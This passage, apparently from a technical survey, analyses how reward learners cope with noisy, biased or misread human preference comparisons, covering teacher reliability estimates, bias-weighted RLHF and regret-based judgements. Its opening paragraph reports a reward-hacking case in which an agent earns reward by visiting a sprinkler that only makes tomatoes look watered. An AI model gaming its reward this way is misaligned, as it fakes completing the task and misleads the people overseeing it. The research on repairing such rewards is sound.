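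*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) includes an experiment in which the expert is noisier than the learner assumes. The learner starts from an imperfect reward function written by a human and learns a correction to add to it. In each round, it trains a policy on the current reward, and an expert compares that policy's trajectories with those of a reference policy. In the test task, an agent has to water tomatoes, but it can also get the handwritten reward by visiting a sprinkler that only makes the tomatoes look watered.

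The simulated expert followed the logistic curve with every difference in return divided by a temperature T. Raising T from 1 to 1.1, which lowers a 90% chance of a correct answer to 88%, did not affect performance, but raising it to 2 did. Besides producing more wrong answers, T = 2 may have caused a problem of scale. The answers imply differences in return half as large as the true ones, so the correction has to shrink the handwritten reward as well as repair it. A learner that estimated T could avoid the scale problem, but it would still need more answers to make up for the wrong ones.

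### Estimating reliability from the answers

Once the length of w is fixed, the answers contain information about the expert's reliability. IBPS ignores this information because it assumes a new threshold for each judgement and a fixed M. A small change would let it use the information, which is to update a belief about M together with the belief about w. Suppose that in the three-candidate example the learner starts by considering M = 0.25 and M = 1 equally likely. After the first two answers, which are consistent, the probability of M = 0.25 is 0.51. When the expert contradicts herself about the first pair, it falls to 0.33, and the learner starts to treat her as less reliable. This method assumes that M stays the same throughout the run, even if the individual thresholds vary.

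Reliability matters more when the learner can choose whom to ask. Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues (2026), in *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning*, study several teachers who share one utility function but differ in query cost and in reliability β, which plays the role of γ. At each step, the learner either asks a teacher to compare two items or pulls one of several "arms", each of which produces items at random with fixed but unknown probabilities. When it pulls an arm, it sees the resulting item but not the item's utility.

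The learner keeps a belief over the utilities and over what each arm produces. It simulates possible sequences of actions and questions, then picks the next step with the highest expected total discounted utility. Unlike the one-step criteria EUS and EPU, this planning includes the value of later questions. The learner chooses when to ask and which teacher to ask, but the pairs to compare are random.

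In the main test, the learner recommended one of three conferences to a student and could ask three professors which types of paper were most relevant. The professors' β values were 0, 0.01 and 50, and the learner knew them. Over 20 tasks, with 25 runs of 1,000 steps each, active teacher selection earned more reward and estimated the utilities more accurately than learners that stopped asking after 50, 100 or 200 steps. A learner that could decide when to ask but got a random professor usually failed to find the best conference.

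The comparison with the fixed schedules was uneven because those learners relied on the professor with β = 0.01. When two trajectories differ in utility by 8, she picks the better one only 52% of the time. Active selection's advantage therefore comes from both better timing and a much better teacher.

Freedman and colleagues point out that a noisier teacher can be more informative than a nearly perfect one, because the frequency of mistakes reveals the size of a utility difference. This works best at moderate noise. With β = 0.3, a teacher is right 86% of the time when the utility difference is 6 and 92% when it is 8, and about 300 answers would distinguish the two differences with 95% confidence. With β = 0.01, the teacher is right 51.5% and 52.0% of the time, and distinguishing them would take roughly 100,000 answers.

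To estimate reliability, the learner asks every teacher about the same pair many times. If a teacher picks the worse item with probability P, her estimated reliability is

β̂ = ln(1/P − 1)

A teacher who is wrong 20% of the time gets a β̂ of 1.39, and one who is wrong 40% of the time gets 0.41, so the first is about 3.4 times as reliable. The two estimates are comparable because both teachers judged the same pair. To turn β̂ into β, the learner has to divide it by the utility difference between the items, which is usually unknown.

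Freedman and colleagues tested this on two simulated teachers with β values of 0.01 and 1, and rescaled the estimates so that the larger was 1. The mean squared error over 100 simulations was 0.061, or a typical error of about 0.25. Estimates this accurate can separate a nearly useless teacher from a good one, but can't rank teachers of similar quality. With only 20 answers from the teacher who errs 20% of the time, the estimate of 1.39 would have a standard error of 0.56, so the method suits a large pool of annotators better than a robot's single expert.

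The method also assumes that the learner knows which item in the pair is better and that all the teachers want the same thing. A teacher who sincerely prefers the "worse" item would get a negative β̂, which the model doesn't allow. If she preferred the better item, but less strongly than the others do, she would look unreliable. Freedman and colleagues warn that reliability estimates could correlate with education or cultural background, and that the learner might then stop asking some groups.

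In a second test, the "teachers" were a symptom survey, an antigen test and a laboratory test for COVID-19, and the arms were two vaccines and no vaccine. The researchers set β from published data on each test's accuracy. The active learner identified the better vaccine using few expensive tests. A baseline that picked arms at random and never tested anyone earned slightly more on average, but didn't learn which vaccine worked better.

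### When noisy answers are enough

The information in a teacher's mistakes also explains some surprising results in the theory of linear utilities. Ge and colleagues distinguish between predicting which of two options has the higher utility and recovering the utility's weights. They ask whether a learner can reach each goal with a manageable number of answers, both when someone else supplies the pairs and when the learner chooses them. In the table, m is the number of features, ε is the tolerated error and δ is the tolerated chance of failure.

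| Goal and answers | Pairs supplied | Pairs chosen by the learner |
|---|---|---|
| Predict, error-free | Yes, with answers growing as (m + log(1/δ))/ε | Yes |
| Predict, noisy | Only if the pairs are varied enough | Yes, under conditions on the noise |
| Recover weights, error-free | Not for every supply of pairs | Yes, with m log(√m/ε) questions |
| Recover weights, noisy | Yes, with a known noise curve and varied pairs | Yes, by repeating each question |

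Noise prevents reliable prediction when the supply of trajectory pairs contains only near ties. With γ = 10 and a margin of 0.01, the expert is right 52.5% of the time, and the learner needs about 1,100 answers to be 95% sure that the majority is right. At a margin of 0.001, it needs a hundred times as many. The same problem arises with any curve that passes smoothly through one half at zero margin, including the ridge curve. This matters less for a robot than it seems, because mistakes about near ties lose little utility.

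Noise can make it easier to recover the weights from supplied pairs. When one option in each pair is better on every feature, only noisy answers reveal anything about non-negative weights. With logistic noise, the error of the best-fitting weights shrinks as √((m + log(1/δ))/n) after n answers, as long as the pairs differ in every direction, so halving the error takes about four times as many answers. Ge and colleagues extend this result to other curves that satisfy a strong form of log-concavity. The extension doesn't cover the ridge curve, which is not log-concave.

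This advantage depends on knowing the size of the noise. Suppose the weights add up to one, the true weights are (0.4, 0.6), and the learner sees many answers about a pair with u−u′ = (0.2, 0.1). The margin is 0.14, so with γ = 10 the expert is right 80% of the time. A learner that assumes γ = 8 infers a margin of 0.175. Only the weights (0.75, 0.25) give this margin, so a 20% error in γ makes the less important feature look three times as important as the other.

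A learner that chooses its own pairs can avoid this dependence. For example, it could show the expert a pair with u−u′ = (0.3, −0.2), which has a margin of zero under the true weights. The expert's answers would split evenly whatever γ is, and they would not do so under any other weights that add up to one. The algorithm of Ge and colleagues searches for such balanced pairs by majority vote, so it needs γ only to decide how often to repeat a question.

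Their theorem doesn't support their further conclusion that, under logistic noise, this search needs far fewer answers than fitting weights to supplied pairs. Near zero, the logistic curve with γ = 1 rises by only a quarter of the margin, so the number of repetitions needed for each question grows as m/ε². Fitting weights to varied pairs needs a total number of answers that grows at about the same rate. The benefit of choosing pairs is that the learner doesn't need someone else to supply useful ones or an exact value of γ, but it must assume that the expert is right more often than wrong on every pair.

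### Mistakes that favour one feature

An expert with a systematic bias violates that last assumption. Suppose a robot arm's trajectories have two features, speed and smoothness, and the expert's true weights are B = (0.6, 0.8). Fast movements impress her while she watches, so she answers as though the weight on speed were 1.07. The vector (1.07, 0.8) points in the same direction as D = (0.8, 0.6), so she ranks trajectories as an expert with weights D would.

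The learner starts with equal probabilities for B and D and assumes logistic noise with γ = 10. It shows the expert 30 pairs with u−u′ = (0.3, −0.3), so the first trajectory in each pair is faster and less smooth. The first is worse by 0.06 under B and better by 0.06 under D. Each "better" answer multiplies the odds of D against B by 1.8, and each "worse" answer divides them by the same factor. The next table gives the typical result for this expert and for two others with the same true weights and no bias.

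| Expert | Chance of the wrong answer, "better" | Typical number in 30 | Resulting odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unbiased, γ = 10 | 35% | 11 | 120 to 1 for B |
| Unbiased, γ = 5 | 43% | 13 | 11 to 1 for B |
| Biased towards speed, γ = 10 | 69% | 21 | 1,300 to 1 for D |

Extra random noise slows learning, but the learner's belief still moves towards the true weights. With the biased expert, more answers make the learner more confident in the wrong weights. After 60 answers in the same proportion, the odds for D would be about 1.8 million to one. Estimating her reliability would make this worse, because her answers match those of an unbiased expert with weights D and γ = 13.3. The learner would conclude that she is more reliable than it had assumed.

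Research on learning from demonstrations has found similar effects. *Human irrationality* (2021) simulated people with several kinds of irrationality. A learner that knew the right kind did much better than one that always assumed logistic noise, and this difference was much larger than any caused by the irrationalities themselves. In one example, a short-sighted person heads for a nearby reward because she doesn't look far enough ahead to see a better one. The learner that assumes logistic noise concludes that the distant reward can't be much better.

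How close the noise model has to be is less clear. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) proves that an arbitrarily small error in the model can cause a large error in the learned reward. But the reward error grows at most in proportion to the model error under further assumptions, one of which sets aside the problem that different rewards can explain the same behaviour. In experiments with several biases, the learned reward consistently improved as the assumed behaviour came closer to the real behaviour.

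### Giving less weight to suspect answers

A designer who suspects a bias can reduce its influence without modelling it in full. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, do this for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains language models on people's comparisons of their responses. An LLM acting as a judge estimates the probability D_f that a cognitive bias influenced the annotator's choice. The learner then sets the reliability of that comparison to

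β = 1/(1+e^(−k(θ−D_f)))

Here θ is the level of suspicion at which β is one half, and k controls how sharply β drops around θ. With k = 10 and θ = 0.5, for example, β is 0.95 for a choice with D_f = 0.2 and 0.05 for one with D_f = 0.8. When β is close to zero, every candidate reward gives the choice a probability close to one half, so the comparison has almost no effect.

Horter and colleagues tested this on questions designed to trigger known biases, each with a less biased and a more biased response. They simulated annotators who chose the biased response more often, trained a language model on those choices, and measured how often it gave the correct answer. The larger dataset covered 29 biases, and the model scored 42.4% on it before this training.

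| Biased choices per unbiased choice | Score with β = 1 throughout | Score with adjusted β |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

When biased choices outnumbered unbiased ones three to one, other fixed values of β and random values did about as badly as β = 1. The improvement therefore came from lowering β for the right comparisons.

The results depended heavily on how often the judge detected each bias. Scores rose by over 80 percentage points for the 21 biases that it detected more than 85% of the time, but by at most one point for the four that it detected less than 55% of the time. The researchers also used 20 labelled examples of each bias to reverse the judge's verdict where it was consistently wrong, and tuned k and θ on examples with known answers. The method therefore relies on someone being able to identify the unbiased answer in at least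 a small sample.

That is harder when the expert's preferences are the only standard. In the robot-arm example, suppose the learner cuts γ to a tenth for every answer that favours speed. The 21 suspect answers then count for little, and the odds become 63 to 1 for B, which is correct. But an expert whose weights really are D would typically say "better" 19 times in 30, and the same cut would wrongly give odds of 235 to 1 for B. Horter and colleagues acknowledge the risk of paternalism and argue for intervening only where psychologists have firmly established that people choose less rationally.

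The adjusted β is also not a proper noise model. It depends on which response the annotator chose, so for a given reward, the probabilities of the two possible answers no longer add up to one. The learner in *Asking Smarter Questions* avoids this problem by setting reliability before the expert answers.

### Regret and summed reward

Sometimes the expert's answers look mistaken only because the learner has the wrong idea of what she is judging. Most methods, including IBPS, assume that she compares the summed reward of two trajectories. She may instead judge by regret, which measures how far each decision fell short of the best one available. For a short clip,

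regret = sum over steps of [V*(s_t) − Q*(s_t, a_t)]

V*(s_t) is the expected reward from state s_t onwards under an optimal policy. Q*(s_t, a_t) is the same quantity if the robot first takes action a_t.

Suppose a vehicle loses 1 point per move, gains 1 per coin and gains 50 at a goal five moves away. In one clip it makes three moves away from the goal and collects two coins, for a total of −1. In a second clip it makes three moves towards the goal, for a total of −3. The first clip has the higher summed reward, but it leaves the vehicle eight moves from the goal, with a best possible total of 41 instead of the 45 available at the start. Its regret is therefore 4, while the second clip has a regret of zero. A learner that assumes summed reward would treat a preference for the second clip as a mistake, or as evidence that coins are worth less than they are.

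The two standards agree when each action has only one possible result and both trajectories start in the same state and run until the task ends. This problem therefore affects IBPS less than methods that use short clips, although one robot can still be much closer to its goal than another if trajectories stop at a fixed cutoff. In the reward-repair study, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also used full trajectories for this reason. They note that regret fits people's judgements of short clips better, but that it's unclear whether people use it for full trajectories.

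When chance affects the outcome, an expert could also judge by expected return, which credits a robot for reaching a good position through luck. Regret penalises the risky decision even if it turned out well.

*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a designer can get people to follow the preference model, rather than changing the model to fit them. The researchers taught participants the rewards in a grid-world delivery game, then asked them to compare clips. In the first experiment, with 124 participants, some saw each clip's summed reward, some saw its regret, and a control group saw neither. Both kinds of information brought people's choices closer to the corresponding model (p < 0.01). The researchers had to fit a scale for the rewards before measuring this, because rescaling the rewards has the same effect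 as changing the noise.

Nobody can display those numbers in practice, because calculating them requires the reward function that the learner is trying to find. In a second experiment, the researchers therefore taught one group to work out summed reward and another to work out regret, with ten participants in each group. Both groups followed the model they were taught more closely than the control group did (p < 0.01). Training in regret also improved the learned reward function, but training in summed reward did not. Changing only the wording of the question had significant effects for some models in some settings.

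Participants learned a method in the delivery game and then judged clips from a different game. Those trained in summed reward still followed it, but those trained in regret did no better than the control group. The researchers suspect fatigue, since regret is harder to calculate and these participants reported more trouble concentrating. Even successful training assumes that people know what they value and only need help applying it. The participants had learned the rewards beforehand, but an expert judging a robot may still be working out what she wants as she watches.
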